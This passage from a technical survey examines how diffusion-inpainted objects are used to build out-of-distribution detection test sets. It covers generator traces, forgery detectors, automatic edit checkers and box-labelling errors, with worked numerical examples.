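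The mask covers the entire picture and the denoising strength is 0.6. A full mask removes the photograph from the inpainting network's extra inputs, so the network receives the original image only through the starting mixture. On the Stable Diffusion schedule given earlier, the original has a coefficient of about 0.40 at step 600, so much of the panda's colour and layout remains.

An ordinary image classifier then examines the result. If $g_i$ is its logit for known class $i$, the program computes

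$$L = m - \tau \log \sum_i e^{g_i/\tau}$$

where $m$ and $\tau$ are constants. The logarithm is large when the classifier strongly recognises at least one known class. The program works out how a small change in the starting noise $e$ would change $L$, adjusts the noise by

$$e \leftarrow e - r\,\nabla_e L$$

with a fixed step size $r$, and generates the picture again. It does this three times.

As printed, these formulas lower $L$, which makes the classifier recognise a known class more strongly and would pull the picture back towards the training classes. Li and colleagues describe the opposite, with background elements gradually replacing the panda. Either the published sign is a mistake, or the prompt moves the picture away from the panda while the adjustment holds it back. The constant $m$ does not affect the adjustment, so nothing in the formula stops the picture at the boundary. The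 prompt, the step size and the number of rounds determine where it ends up.

Training with these pictures lowered the average FPR95 on four sets of real photographs to 14.27%, compared with 21.93% for pictures made directly from the names of other objects and 25.40% without any generated pictures. Near outliers were still difficult to detect, with an FPR95 of 71.68% on a separate benchmark, compared with 17.11% for far outliers.

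Some of the results would make poor test objects. Turning lipsticks into flowers is a clear change of kind, but another edit separates a cheeseburger into its ingredients, and people might reasonably still call the result a cheeseburger. Removing a panda from a photograph and leaving only bamboo may produce a valid outlier for a classifier that labels whole images, but removing a car from a street photograph leaves no outlier to detect.

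### Moving the prompt away from the class name

Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025), in *Dream-Box*, set the distance in the text instead of the picture. Their method also produces training data. CLIP's text encoder turns a class name $c$, such as "bus", into a list of numbers $\zeta(c)$, and the program adds random noise before passing it to the inpainting model:

$$\rho(c) = \zeta(c) + \sigma\epsilon$$

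Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets how far the prompt moves from the name. They tried five values of $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 5. Up to 1.0, most of the painted objects still looked like the original class. At 5.0, the pictures no longer contained anything identifiable. A value of 2.5 produced the best detector, but the objects still varied in how much they differed from the originals. One bus remained a bus, one bottle became unrecognisable and one dog vanished.

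No fixed value of $\sigma$ guarantees a correct label, because the same amount of noise can produce an ID object labelled OOD in one photograph and an empty patch in another.

Isaac-Medina and Breckon also wrote 20 prompts that keep the class name but describe an impossible version of the object, such as a transparent bus or one that floats in mid-air. These outliers stayed closer to the original objects and gave an FPR95 of 59.37% on COCO images, compared with 65.03% for the noisy prompts. Both results were worse than those of an earlier method that creates outliers only in the detector's internal features (47.77%) and a simple score that needs no artificial outliers (56.89%).

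A transparent bus does not belong among the outliers in a test set, even if it is useful in training. Only its appearance is new, so a detector that classifies it as a bus is correct.

They skipped every object whose box covered 2,000 pixels or less, because Stable Diffusion sometimes erased small objects instead of replacing them. A box of that size is about 45 × 45 pixels, or 31 latent cells. The rule prevents many empty edits but, like the 3,000-pixel minimum described earlier, leaves out distant objects.

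### When no sensible object is left

Very unusual requests also make the generator less reliable. *MObI* (2025), a method for inserting objects into driving scenes from a reference picture, gave unpredictable results when the reference came from a completely different domain. It could also fail when the position clashed with the scene, as with a lorry on the pavement. Objects other than cars and pedestrians looked plausible but were apparently of lower quality. This makes scores on near and far outliers hard to compare. A detector may do better on the far ones because they differ more from its training data, or because the generator painted them badly.

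The simplest failure is an empty edit, which adds no new object. Mütze and colleagues found that some of their edits only altered the background slightly or removed the original object without replacing it. They discarded these by hand, which left 3,539 of the 3,580 edits. If the other 41 had stayed in the test, no detector could have legitimately found more than 98.9% of the labelled objects. All of their objects covered at least 3,000 pixels, and the share of empty edits would probably be higher with smaller ones.

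In anomaly segmentation, an empty patch labelled OOD does the same harm as a regenerated car.

Malformed objects are harder to judge. If the model is asked for a sheep and paints a pale smear with three legs, the smear belongs to no training class, so the OOD label is defensible. But a detector that flags it may be reacting to the distortion, and could still miss a well-formed sheep. Shapelessness alone is no reason to reject an edit, though, because real roads have shredded tyres and crumpled tarpaulins on them. A more useful test is whether a person can identify the object without having seen the prompt.

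If the model paints the word "sheep" on the road, the result resembles a road marking, so it is reasonable for a detector to treat it as part of the road.

Random word combinations can fail even when the model paints a clear, solid object, because the hybrids that Mütze and colleagues made have no agreed identity. They can still test whether a detector notices an object, since that does not depend on what the object is called. With the plain prompt "object", Grounding DINO found 2,957 of the 3,539 hybrids (84%). The hybrids are less suitable for testing whether a detector separates ID from OOD objects, because nobody can settle whether "car" is a wrong answer for one that looks something like a van.

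The same two outcomes therefore mean different things depending on what the edit shows:

| What the edit shows | The detector flags it as OOD | The detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear near outlier, such as a mannequin | It separates two kinds that look alike | It confuses them, or overlooks the object |
| A clear far outlier, such as a sofa | It detects an easy outlier | It has a serious blind spot |
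| An ID object with an odd appearance, such as a transparent bus | A false alarm, counted as a success | A correct decision, counted as a miss |
| Empty road | A false alarm, counted as a success | A correct decision, counted as a miss |
| A distorted shape | It may be reacting to the distortion | Hard to interpret without knowing what the shape is |
| A mixture of random nouns | It finds the object unfamiliar, whatever it is | It may have missed an outlier or recognised a known class |

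## Traces the generator leaves in the image

An OOD detector that flags a convincingly inpainted sheep may be reacting to wool that is slightly smoother than in a real photograph, rather than to an unfamiliar kind of object. If so, its results on inpainted objects will overstate how well it detects real ones, and it may miss a real sheep on the road.

### Where the traces come from

Nebioglu and colleagues explain why sensor noise is the first detail that the autoencoder loses. The decoder learns largely by minimising squared error, so for a given set of latents $z$ it returns something close to the average of all the photographs $x$ that would produce them. The variance of a photograph splits into two parts:

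$$\text{Var}(x) = \text{Var}(E[x \mid z]) + E[\text{Var}(x \mid z)]$$

The decoder reproduces what the latents record and loses the rest. Sensor noise is random and takes a lot of numbers to describe, so the latents barely record it and nearly all of it is lost. If texture gives a patch of asphalt a variance of 25 and noise adds 4, a decoder that keeps all the texture and none of the noise returns a patch with a variance of 25 instead of 29. This is only an approximation, because developers also train autoencoders to produce sharp, realistic detail, but Nebioglu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models such as FLUX.1.

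Inside the mask, the diffusion model adds a trace of its own. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, argue that these models learn broad structure more readily than fine random variation, so painted areas come out smoother than photographed ones. Their forgery detector measures this at each pixel $p$:

$$L(p) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{q} \tanh\left(\frac{\lVert I(p)-I(q)\rVert^2}{\tau^2}\right)$$

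The sum runs over the eight neighbours $q$ of the pixel, $I$ is a pixel's colour and $\tau$ sets the sensitivity. With $\tau = 10$, a neighbour that differs by 5 levels adds 0.24 to the sum and one that differs by 2 levels adds 0.04. A neighbour across a sharp edge that differs by 50 levels adds 1, the maximum. A painted sheep should therefore show up as a region of low values. A clear sky or a plain wall does too, so the detector also uses SAM to tell naturally smooth areas from painted ones.

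At the edge of the mask, they expect a narrow line of high values instead, because the program joins generated latents to those of the photograph there, and neighbouring pixels no longer fit together as they would in a single exposure.

Other changes are large enough to see. De Jorge and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion slightly altered textures around the new object and sometimes changed lane markings noticeably. If a detector flags a distorted lane marking, the test counts a false alarm because the marking is labeled as ordinary road, even though it looks odd.

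### Putting the original background back

Nebioglu and colleagues studied which of these traces forgery detectors use. Their Inpainting Exchange study has 30,000 sets of three images: a real photograph, an ordinary inpainted version, and an "exchanged" version that keeps the inpainted region but restores every original pixel outside the mask. Cityscapes supplied 12,041 of the photographs. They saved all three versions as JPEG files in the same way, because a difference in file format would reveal which images were fake.

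The exchange cut the accuracy of two commercial services from 91.4% and 92.6% to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. It should make little difference to a forgery detector that recognises painted content. Of 14 research detectors, the best on exchanged images still reached 81.1%, but it caught only 56% of the edits that covered up to a fifth of the picture, and most painted road obstacles are smaller than that.

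To find the cause, they varied the painted content and the background separately. One detector, Corvi2023, gave these results:

| Image | Share classified as fake |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, with nothing painted | 91% |
| Ordinary inpainting | 89% |
| Ordinary inpainting with the original object put back | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainting with the original background put back | 11% |
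| RePaint, which works on pixels and has no autoencoder | 10% |

The detector was mostly reacting to the autoencoder. Nebioglu and colleagues also compared the background's frequency spectrum, which records how much an image varies at each level of detail from coarse to fine, before and after editing. Full inpainting moved the spectrum by 18.4 units, and the autoencoder alone moved it by 17.9, or 97.3% as much. That percentage applies only to the background, because inside the mask the diffusion model creates all the content, and the study does not separate its trace from the autoencoder's there.

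The painted region still contains a trace of the generator after the exchange. Corvi2023 was about 75% accurate for both kinds of edit when it received only that region. A network trained on crops of painted regions reached 88.7% accuracy on new crops.

The join itself contributed little, as accuracy stayed between 53% and 62% across seven ways of making it, from a hard edge to gradual blends. Newer generators leave a weaker but still clear trace in the background. Corvi2023 reached 88.2% on ordinary inpainting by FLUX.1 Fill, compared with 95.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

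Looking at the images is a poor substitute for such measurements. In one study, 153 participants recognised 63.8% of the ordinary inpainted images and 56.2% of the exchanged ones as edited, but also mistook 28.4% of the real photographs for edited ones.

### Painted regions stand out pixel by pixel

In anomaly segmentation, restoring the original background may make the painted object easier to pick out. Ordinary inpainting passes both the sheep and the street through the autoencoder, so both carry its trace. Once the tester restores the street, only the sheep carries the trace, which then coincides almost exactly with the area labelled OOD. POC's blend has this effect because it pastes only the object back into the photograph, though it also removes the altered lane markings.

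Results on COinCO, a collection of COCO photographs with one object replaced in each, show how easy this can be. Yang and colleagues ran four forgery localisers, which predict which pixels are fake, on 2,402 of its images. The correct answer was the whole box the generator repainted, including any background.

| Localiser | AUROC | AP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 97.4% | 90.3% | 76.5% |
| PSCC-Net | 95.4% | 79.5% | 46.8% |
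| TruFor | 93.4% | 73.6% | 55.9% |
| ManTraNet | 84.9% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

F1 combines precision and recall at one fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues caution that AUROC and accuracy are high here because most pixels are authentic. A map that marked nothing would also have high accuracy, and large areas of easy background can raise AUROC too. CAT-Net's AP of 90.3% is therefore the more convincing figure.

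CAT-Net detects irregularities in JPEG compression, so it can work without identifying whether a region shows a horse or a refrigerator. The other localisers also seem to make little use of what the objects are, since the localisers' results improved when Yang and colleagues multiplied scores by five inside objects that did not belong in the scene.

### Do OOD detectors react to the traces?

These results come from forgery detectors trained to find such traces. The results show that the traces are in the image, but an OOD detector may not respond to them. A network that has learned to recognise cars in noisy, blurred and compressed photographs is probably insensitive to small differences in noise.

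In the Inpainting Exchange study, an existing forgery detector built on CLIP's features scored only 55.2% on ordinary inpainted images, while a CLIP network that Nebioglu and colleagues trained on such images scored 98.4%. An OOD detector trained on inpainted outliers could likewise learn to rely on the generator's traces. Similarly, a classifier in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) that was given noise-distorted photographs as example outliers quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier.

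A direct test would give an OOD detector the same object with and without generator traces. Such a test seems to be missing from the literature. The closest substitute uses pasted objects, not inpainted ones. Blum and colleagues made two test sets in 2019 by pasting objects from the web into Cityscapes photographs. For the June set they improved the pasting, adding motion blur, blur that depends on distance, and a glow that imitates overexposure. The AP of some methods then fell sharply:

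| What the anomaly score is based on | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Spread of predictions over repeated runs | 52.1% | 54.7% |
| Extra class trained on unlabelled regions | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Learned density of features, one layer | 61.2% | 30.4% |
| Learned density of features, several layers | 78.9% | 41.9% |

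The three methods that compare a pixel's internal features with those of the training data lost between 14 and 37 points, while the other three stayed about the same or gained. Blum and colleagues conclude that such methods are sensitive to visual appearance. The objects also changed between March and June, so the better pasting may not explain the whole drop. But if the June objects had been harder to detect, the other three methods would probably have lost points too. The share of outlier pixels hardly changed, so it can't explain the drop.

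Evidence from training is more reassuring. De Jorge and colleagues fine-tuned three detectors on objects inpainted by POC and compared them with the same detectors fine-tuned on pasted objects of the same COCO classes. Inpainting raised AuPRC by 8 to 11 points on the real obstacles of Lost and Found. Detectors that relied mainly on Stable Diffusion's traces would have gained little there, because those photographs contain none. On the web images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, however, AuPRC for one of the three detectors fell from 78.3% to 68.0%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar scenes limit the benefit of realistic training objects, but reliance on Stable Diffusion's traces could also contribute.

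### What the controls can rule out

De Jorge and colleagues inpaint cars and people into POC's test sets as a precaution, following the Fishyscapes benchmark. If a detector gives these objects low anomaly scores and inpainted sheep high ones, the trace left by inpainting is not enough on its own to trigger it.

This control is weak if the tester reports only one overall score. Suppose a detector gives every painted pixel the same high score and every photographed pixel a low one. If each of POC's 25 OOD names and 6 ID names comes up equally often and all objects cover the same area, 25/31 of the painted pixels are OOD, and the detector has an AP of about 81% even though it can't tell OOD objects from ID ones. Its FPR95 under convention (b) is close to zero, because painted cars and people make up a tiny share of all ordinary pixels. For two of the methods, the detectors that de Jorge and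 colleagues fine-tuned reached an AuPRC of 88% to 96% on the Cityscapes version, so under these assumptions they were doing more than detecting painted pixels. A separate false-alarm rate for the painted ID objects would measure this directly.

Painted ID objects can score high for reasons other than the generator's traces. For example, even a detector that ignores fine texture may give a high score to a car with misshapen wheels. A detector could also respond to traces only when the object fits no known class, and testing it on painted cars would then not reveal that it responds to traces at all.

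Restoring the original pixels outside the object removes any changes to lane markings and the autoencoder's effect on the street. Traces of the generator can remain inside the object, and for a detector that scores pixels, the restoration sharpens the contrast between the object and the street.

Passing an untouched photograph through the autoencoder isolates the effect of lost detail, because nothing else in the picture changes. If a detector's scores for ordinary road and cars rise, it is sensitive to that loss. A tester can also process a photograph of a real outlier, such as a crate from Lost and Found, and copy only the processed crate back into the original. The two pictures then show the same crate, but one has an autoencoder trace that stops at the crate's outline. Equal scores would rule out a reaction to that trace, but not to the diffusion model's smoother texture, which neither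 picture contains.

Unedited photographs of real outliers are the only test objects with no generator traces. But these outliers usually differ from inpainted ones in kind, size and setting too, so a gap between a detector's scores on the two sets has several possible causes.

A test on unedited photographs must also include examples of both possible answers. Yang and colleagues trained small models on COinCO to judge whether an object's size, location and surrounding objects suit the scene. To check that the models had not learned inpainting artefacts, they tested them on 2,000 unedited COCO photographs, where accuracy was between 83% and 91%. But they counted every object in those photographs as suitable, so a model that labelled an object "suitable" whenever it found no trace of a generator would have scored 100%. The equivalent mistake for an OOD detector would be to test it on unedited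 street photographs that contain no outliers.

### Separating novelty from paint

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish test images for classifiers by their visual and semantic similarity to the training data. A tester of inpainted objects can similarly sort objects into four groups, by whether they are real or inpainted and whether they are ID or OOD. The average anomaly scores below are invented.

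| Detector | Real ID | Inpainted ID | Real OOD | Inpainted OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A test that compares inpainted outliers with real cars and people sees only the first and last columns of scores. There B has the widest gap, 0.65, ahead of A with 0.62 and C with 0.60. The inpainted ID objects split that gap into two parts:

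$$\underbrace{s_{\text{inp,OOD}} - s_{\text{real,ID}}}_{\text{gap in the test}} = \underbrace{(s_{\text{inp,OOD}} - s_{\text{inp,ID}})}_{\text{novelty}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{inp,ID}} - s_{\text{real,ID}})}_{\text{inpainting}}$$

For detector A, novelty accounts for 0.60 and inpainting for 0.02. For B, the figures are 0.15 and 0.50, so B mainly detects inpainting. C's figures, 0.58 and 0.02, are almost the same as A's, and only a test on real outliers can distinguish the two. C separates real outliers from real in-distribution objects by only 0.20, because it reacts to inpainting only on unfamiliar objects.

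Detectors use different scales, so it is better to compare them by AUROC than by average score. The AUROC for inpainted against real ID objects should be close to 0.5, and the AUROC for OOD against ID objects should be similar whether both groups are real or both inpainted.

The groups also need to match in size, distance and lighting. A regenerated car stands where the original stood and is nearly the same size, so a tester could label such cars ID and use them as the inpainted ID group instead of discarding them. Real outliers are harder to match, but even a few dozen would probably be enough to identify a detector like C, whose scores for real and inpainted outliers are far apart.

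### OOD detectors that use inpainting themselves

RONIN, the method that repaints each detected object as a member of its predicted class, raises a further difficulty. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* defines its score as

$$S = \frac{\text{sim}(o,y)^2 \times \text{sim}(o,r)}{\text{sim}(r,y)}$$

where $o$ is the original object, $r$ is the repainted one, $y$ is the class name and sim is a cosine similarity. CLIP compares the pictures with the name, and a separate image network compares the two pictures. A high $S$ means that the object is probably ID.

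The original evaluation of RONIN used only real photographs as test images. RONIN with Stable Diffusion 2 had an AUROC of 92.3% and an FPR95 of 25.4% under convention (a), with Pascal VOC as the training classes and outliers from COCO.

No study seems to have tested RONIN on outliers painted by Stable Diffusion 2, so the likely result has to be inferred. The outlier and RONIN's repainted version would share the same smooth texture and loss of noise, which could raise $\text{sim}(o,r)$. Because $S$ is proportional to that similarity, a 10% rise in similarity would raise $S$ by 10% and make the outlier look more like an ID object. Scores for real cars and people in the same test would not rise in this way, so the test would underrate RONIN. The effect may be small if the image network is mostly insensitive to fine texture.

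The choice of test objects could also favour RONIN. Its developers found that it fails on small, partly hidden or poorly lit objects, which it can't repaint properly. A test set of large, clearly visible inpainted objects leaves out many of these cases.

A tester can check for shared traces by changing the generator inside RONIN. On real COCO outliers, RONIN's AUROC was about 2 points higher with Stable Diffusion 2 than with Kandinsky 2.1. If that lead disappeared or reversed on outliers generated by Stable Diffusion 2, shared traces would be a likely cause. Generating the test objects with an unrelated model would reduce the problem, though most current generators have an autoencoder and may leave similar traces.

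## Checking and labelling the edited object

Suppose a tester asks for a parked car to be replaced with a penguin. Before the picture can go into a test set, someone has to determine whether the masked region contains an object, whether that object is a penguin, whether the car is gone, and exactly where the penguin is. An edit can pass one check and fail another, as when the penguin stands beside a leftover piece of the car's bumper.

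The checks in use cover different parts of this:

| Check | Object present? | Requested object? | Original gone? | Exact position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POC: search for the requested name | yes | yes | no | outline |
| SyncOOD: outline, then overlap with the old box | partly | no | no | box |
| Two-name prompt of Ilyas and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, except for mixtures | box |
| VibeEdit: questions to a vision-language model | yes | yes | yes | only whether it lies mainly inside a marked box |
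| Human review | yes | yes, if the prompt has a clear meaning | yes | only if the reviewer draws it |

POC can skip the third question because it paints objects onto empty road. De Jorge and colleagues search for the object by name because a tool that only separates foreground from background cannot distinguish a bicycle from its rider.

An object is much easier to find when its name and location are known. Given whole Cityscapes photographs and every class name, the same tool, Grounded SAM, produced outlines that overlapped the correct ones by a mean of only 42.0% over all classes, compared with 76% to 82% for three models trained on Cityscapes. A tool can therefore be useful for checking edits even if it would make a poor detector.

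### Why an overlap test accepts a regenerated car

SyncOOD gives SAM a slightly enlarged version of the old box and takes the object outline with the highest confidence. It then draws a new box around that outline and keeps the edit if the new box's overlap with the old one, measured by intersection over union (IoU), is above a threshold. Liu and colleagues use this test to remove new objects that differ greatly in size from the original.

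If the original car's box is 200 × 100 pixels, a regenerated car that fills 190 × 95 pixels of it has an IoU of 18,050/20,000, or 0.90. A well-painted penguin of 40 × 90 pixels in the same place has an IoU of 3,600/20,000, or 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the test accepts the car and rejects the penguin. Raising the threshold makes this worse, because a car fits the box better than any other object does. SAM does not help, because it outlines objects without classifying them.

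The test works better in SyncOOD than this example suggests, because SyncOOD uses prompts for objects similar in size to the original. If the prompts came from a list of animals and household items, the test would mostly select for shape.

### Questions to a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in text, so it can check for a penguin, a leftover car and a mixture of the two. VibeEdit, which Zhao and colleagues presented in October 2026, comes with a detailed set of yes-or-no questions for this purpose. For a replacement, three of them concern the edit itself:

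- Has the new object clearly replaced the old one, mainly inside the marked box?
- Is the old object no longer visible there as the main object?
- Is the new object clearly recognisable, and not a hybrid of old and new?

Three more questions cover whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, and another three cover shape, fit with the scene and visual appeal. The model receives the full picture before and after the edit, with the region marked in red, and matching close-ups. It receives each question in a separate request, with the instruction to answer 0 (no) when uncertain.

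Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, as judge and checked its answers against the majority vote of human raters on 947 questions about 100 edits. The two agreed on 93.0% of the questions. People answered yes to 76.6% and the model to 77.0%.

These figures imply that the model answered yes about 35 times where people said no, and no about 31 times where people said yes. People said no about 222 times, so the model missed roughly 16% of the faults they saw, despite the instruction to be strict. The total combines five kinds of edit and includes questions of taste, so the rate may well be lower for a plain question such as "is the car gone?"

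Errors also accumulate when a tester needs several correct answers about each edit. If each edit had four questions, and the model agreed with people on 93% of answers with independent errors, it would agree with them on all four for only 75% of edits.

Some of the nine questions do not suit a test set of outliers. Filtering for visual appeal, though reasonable for a photo editor, would remove torn mattresses and flattened boxes, which are plausible road hazards. Painting the objects with an editor trained on the same questions is also risky. Zhao and colleagues used them as rewards when training VibeEdit, so it was trained to produce pictures that pass.

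### The checks behind COinCO

The best evidence on how well automatic checkers work comes from COinCO, which Yang and colleagues made in these steps:

1. They pick a random object in a COCO photograph and mask the whole box around it.
2. They draw one of COCO's 80 class names at random and ask Stable Diffusion 2 to paint that object into an enlarged crop, then shrink the result and blend it back in.
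3. YOLOv8x, an object detector trained on COCO, searches the masked region for the requested class. If it finds the object, the edit counts as a success.
4. If not, they paint again, up to three attempts in all. In the later rounds Molmo, a vision-language model, looks for objects that YOLOv8x has missed.
5. They discard the photograph if all three attempts fail.

COinCO's *Inpainting Procedure Details* (2026) describes inpainting as a cascade, in which only the failures of one round go on to the next. About 123,000 COCO photographs yielded 97,722 edited images, 95,320 for training and 2,402 for testing.

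To choose a checker, Yang and colleagues had people label 1,000 edits as successful or failed and ran four detectors on the same edits. Precision is the share of accepted edits that are successful, and recall is the share of successful edits that are accepted. The last two columns convert precision and recall into numbers of edits.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall | Good edits kept, per 100 good | Bad edits admitted, per 100 good |
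|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 76.4% | 93.78% | 67.86% | 68 | 4.5 |
| YOLOv11x | 66.6% | 94.80% | 50.93% | 51 | 2.8 |
| MMDetection | 67.6% | 86.87% | 58.54% | 59 | 8.9 |
| Grounding DINO | 59.5% | 96.14% | 38.66% | 39 | 1.6 |

YOLOv8x accepts 67.86 good edits, which are 93.78% of all the edits it accepts. It therefore accepts 72.4 edits in total, of which 4.5 are bad. The same calculation for Grounding DINO gives 40.2 accepted edits, of which 1.6 are bad.

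The published percentages imply that the sample contained 644 good edits and 356 failures. A checker that accepted every edit would therefore have agreed with people 64.4% of the time, more often than Grounding DINO did. Yang and colleagues treat agreement as the main measure, which makes sense if every lost image matters. For a test set, precision matters more, because new attempts are easy to make and wrong labels do lasting damage. At these rates, collecting 1,000 accepted edits would take about 2,150 attempts with YOLOv8x and 3,860 with Grounding DINO.

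Bad edits make up 6.2% of the edits YOLOv8x accepts and 3.9% of those Grounding DINO accepts. FPR95 under convention (b) starts to climb at 5% contamination. If all the bad edits showed ID objects, contamination would exceed that level with YOLOv8x as the checker but not with Grounding DINO.

The checker's precision also depends on how often the generator fails. YOLOv8x passed 8.15% of the failed edits. If the generator produced three failed edits for every good one, YOLOv8x would pass 24 failed edits for every 68 good ones, and its precision would drop from 94% to 74%. A tester who requests difficult objects therefore can't assume 94% precision.

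Retries have a similar effect, because difficult photographs make up a larger share of the later rounds. Suppose half the photographs yield a good edit 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With YOLOv8x's error rates, 10.7% of the edits accepted in the first round would be bad, and 14.6% of those accepted in the second round would be.

A more basic limit for anyone painting outliers is that every requested object in the comparison belonged to one of the 80 COCO classes that YOLOv8x had learned. YOLOv8x had the best recall in the table, but it has no class for an okapi or a cement mixer and cannot check most of the objects on an outlier list. Grounding DINO accepts any name, but it missed 61% of good edits even when the names were everyday ones. Molmo also accepts any name, and when shown only the masked region, it agreed with people on 82.6% of the 1,000 edits, the highest agreement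 in the comparison. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of its errors were bad edits accepted and how many were good edits rejected.

### Does the object suit the scene?

COinCO also labels whether each new object fits its surroundings. Three vision-language models assess the object's location, its size and whether it commonly appears with the other objects in the picture, and their votes determine the label. These labels matched human judgments in 95.10% of cases. An earlier version of the dataset used only Molmo, which matched human judgments on 370 of 477 images (77.6%), even though the human annotators had agreed unanimously on all 477.

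These labels do not show whether an object is OOD. A refrigerator on a beach is out of context, but it is ID for a detector trained on COCO, which has a refrigerator class. A wheelie bin on a pavement fits the scene but is still an outlier for a model trained on Cityscapes. A vote on size and location could help a tester find animals that hover or are as tall as a house, but using it to remove everything unexpected would defeat the purpose of the test.

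### What the checker throws away

A checker with a recall of 39% discards most of the good edits, and probably not at random. It accepts a penguin in clear view more readily than one that is half in shadow or seen from behind. The discarded penguins may be the ones that would have been difficult for the detector under test, especially if that detector is related to the checker.

Mütze and colleagues checked their hybrids by hand. If they had used Grounding DINO as the checker instead, with the prompt "object" and the same settings as in their test, the check would have removed the 582 hybrids it missed, and its detection rate would have risen from 84% to 100%.

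The checker's selection can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. In this invented example, the generator has painted 1,000 good outliers and the checker accepts 390 of them. Detector A is closely related to the checker and detector B is not.

| Detector | Finds, of all 1,000 | Finds, of the 390 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 (60%) | 370 (95%) |
| B | 700 (70%) | 273 (70%) |

B is the better detector, but the filtered test puts A far ahead.

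Discarding failed edits can also change the mix of objects in the test set. Yang and colleagues found that edits succeeded most often when the requested object was an animal or food, and least often for furniture, appliances and electronics. They attribute this to the generator, but they measured success with the automatic check, so part of the difference may come from what the checker recognises. Either way, if a tester requests equal numbers of animals and household items, and 60% of the animals pass but only 30% of the household items, two thirds of the finished set will be animals.

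Ilyas and colleagues used Grounding DINO to check the inpainted outliers, then trained it and other detectors on them. This does not inflate Grounding DINO's published scores, because the test photographs were real and it was not used to select them. The check may still have narrowed the range of outliers available for training.

### Ways to limit the selection

A checker unrelated to the detectors under test would reduce the bias, but unrelated models are hard to find. Mütze and colleagues report that three of the detectors they compared, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OmDet-Turbo, were trained on the same two datasets, Objects365 and GoldG. Replacing one with another as the checker may therefore leave some of the bias in place.

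A tester can also give the checker information that the detector will not have. The requested name, a close crop and the picture before the edit make a dim or half-hidden penguin easier to confirm. But a model asked only about penguins may accept a vaguely penguin-shaped smear, so the tester still needs to ask about hybrids.

Human review does not depend on any particular detector. At five seconds per picture, one person could look through the 3,580 hybrid edits in about five hours, while COinCO's 97,722 images would take about 136 hours. Mütze and colleagues set a 3,000-pixel minimum to accommodate the limits of human reviewers, and this removed distant obstacles before the review began.

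A cheaper compromise is to let a program do the sorting and have people inspect a random sample of what it rejects. Suppose YOLOv8x sorts 1,000 edits as in the COinCO comparison, and people remove the bad ones from those it accepts. That leaves 437 good edits. People then look at 100 of the 534 rejected edits and find 39 good ones. Each of the 39 stands for 5.34 rejected edits, so the rejected pile holds about 208 good edits. If the detector under test finds 90% of the accepted outliers but only half of the 39, its estimated detection rate is

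$$\frac{0.9 \times 437 + 0.5 \times 208}{437 + 208} = 77\%$$

The accepted edits alone would have given 90%. Using 39 pictures to represent about a third of the good edits makes the estimate less certain. The method also works only for objects the generator managed to paint, so checking won't help if it never produces a recognisable cement mixer.

### Why the box has to fit

An edit can pass every check on its content and still have the wrong label, because the new object rarely has the same shape as the old one. To measure the effect on training, Ilyas and colleagues trained one detector with the original boxes and another with boxes that Grounding DINO fitted to the new objects, then tested both on real photographs.

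| Boxes used in training | AP on RoadObstacle | AP on Lost and Found | AP on ordinary classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original boxes | 1.3% | 1.9% | 33.7% |
| Corrected boxes | 46.9% | 29.3% | 34.5% |

The detector trained on the original boxes was almost useless for outliers, though it still recognised cars and people. Its low AP suggests that it had learned to draw car-sized boxes around unfamiliar objects, and these boxes overlap too little with the true ones to count as correct. Correction also removes boxes around empty patches, so the closer fit may not explain the whole gain.

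The same kind of correction mattered far less in SyncOOD. When Liu and colleagues used the original boxes instead of SAM's, FPR95 under convention (a) rose from 36.44% to 39.55% on COCO photographs and from 13.34% to 13.72% on OpenImages. SyncOOD only learns to classify what is inside boxes that an existing detector has drawn, and a loose box around a penguin still contains mostly useful information about it. Discarding the boxes and training on features of the whole picture raised FPR95 on COCO further, to 48.01%.

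A loose label in a test set lowers the scores of accurate detectors. If the penguin from the earlier example keeps the car's box as its label, a detection box that fits the penguin perfectly has an IoU of only 0.18 with the label. At a threshold of 0.5, the test counts the detection as a false alarm and the penguin as a miss. Smaller labelling errors also lower the score. If every correct box had an IoU of 0.72 with its label, a perfect detector would pass five of the ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and get an average AP of 50%.

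Because of this problem, Mütze and colleagues lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.1 for their single-concept edits. The penguin passes at this lower threshold, but so does a box almost ten times the size of the object it is meant to mark.

The hybrid edits by Mütze and colleagues may also have had loose boxes. At a required overlap of 0.5, Grounding DINO had an AuPRC of about 65% on the real objects and 66% on the hybrids. Averaged over the ten stricter thresholds, its AP was 55% on the real objects but only 20% on the hybrids. Mütze and colleagues suggest that a lack of photorealism caused the drop. Loose boxes would produce the same pattern, because an accurate detection can overlap a loose box by half and still miss the stricter thresholds.

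### Outliers without a label

The opposite error is to leave a painted outlier in the picture without a label. This happens when the checker misses the object and the program deletes the label but keeps the painted pixels.

To measure the harm, Ilyas and colleagues removed the labels of 2,741 outliers from 20 classes but left the objects in the images. AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0% for a detector that uses no text and from 29.3% to 20.1% for their version of Grounding DINO. When they removed the objects as well, AP fell only to 25.8% and 28.4%, respectively. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the unlabelled objects, which trained the detectors to treat outliers as background.

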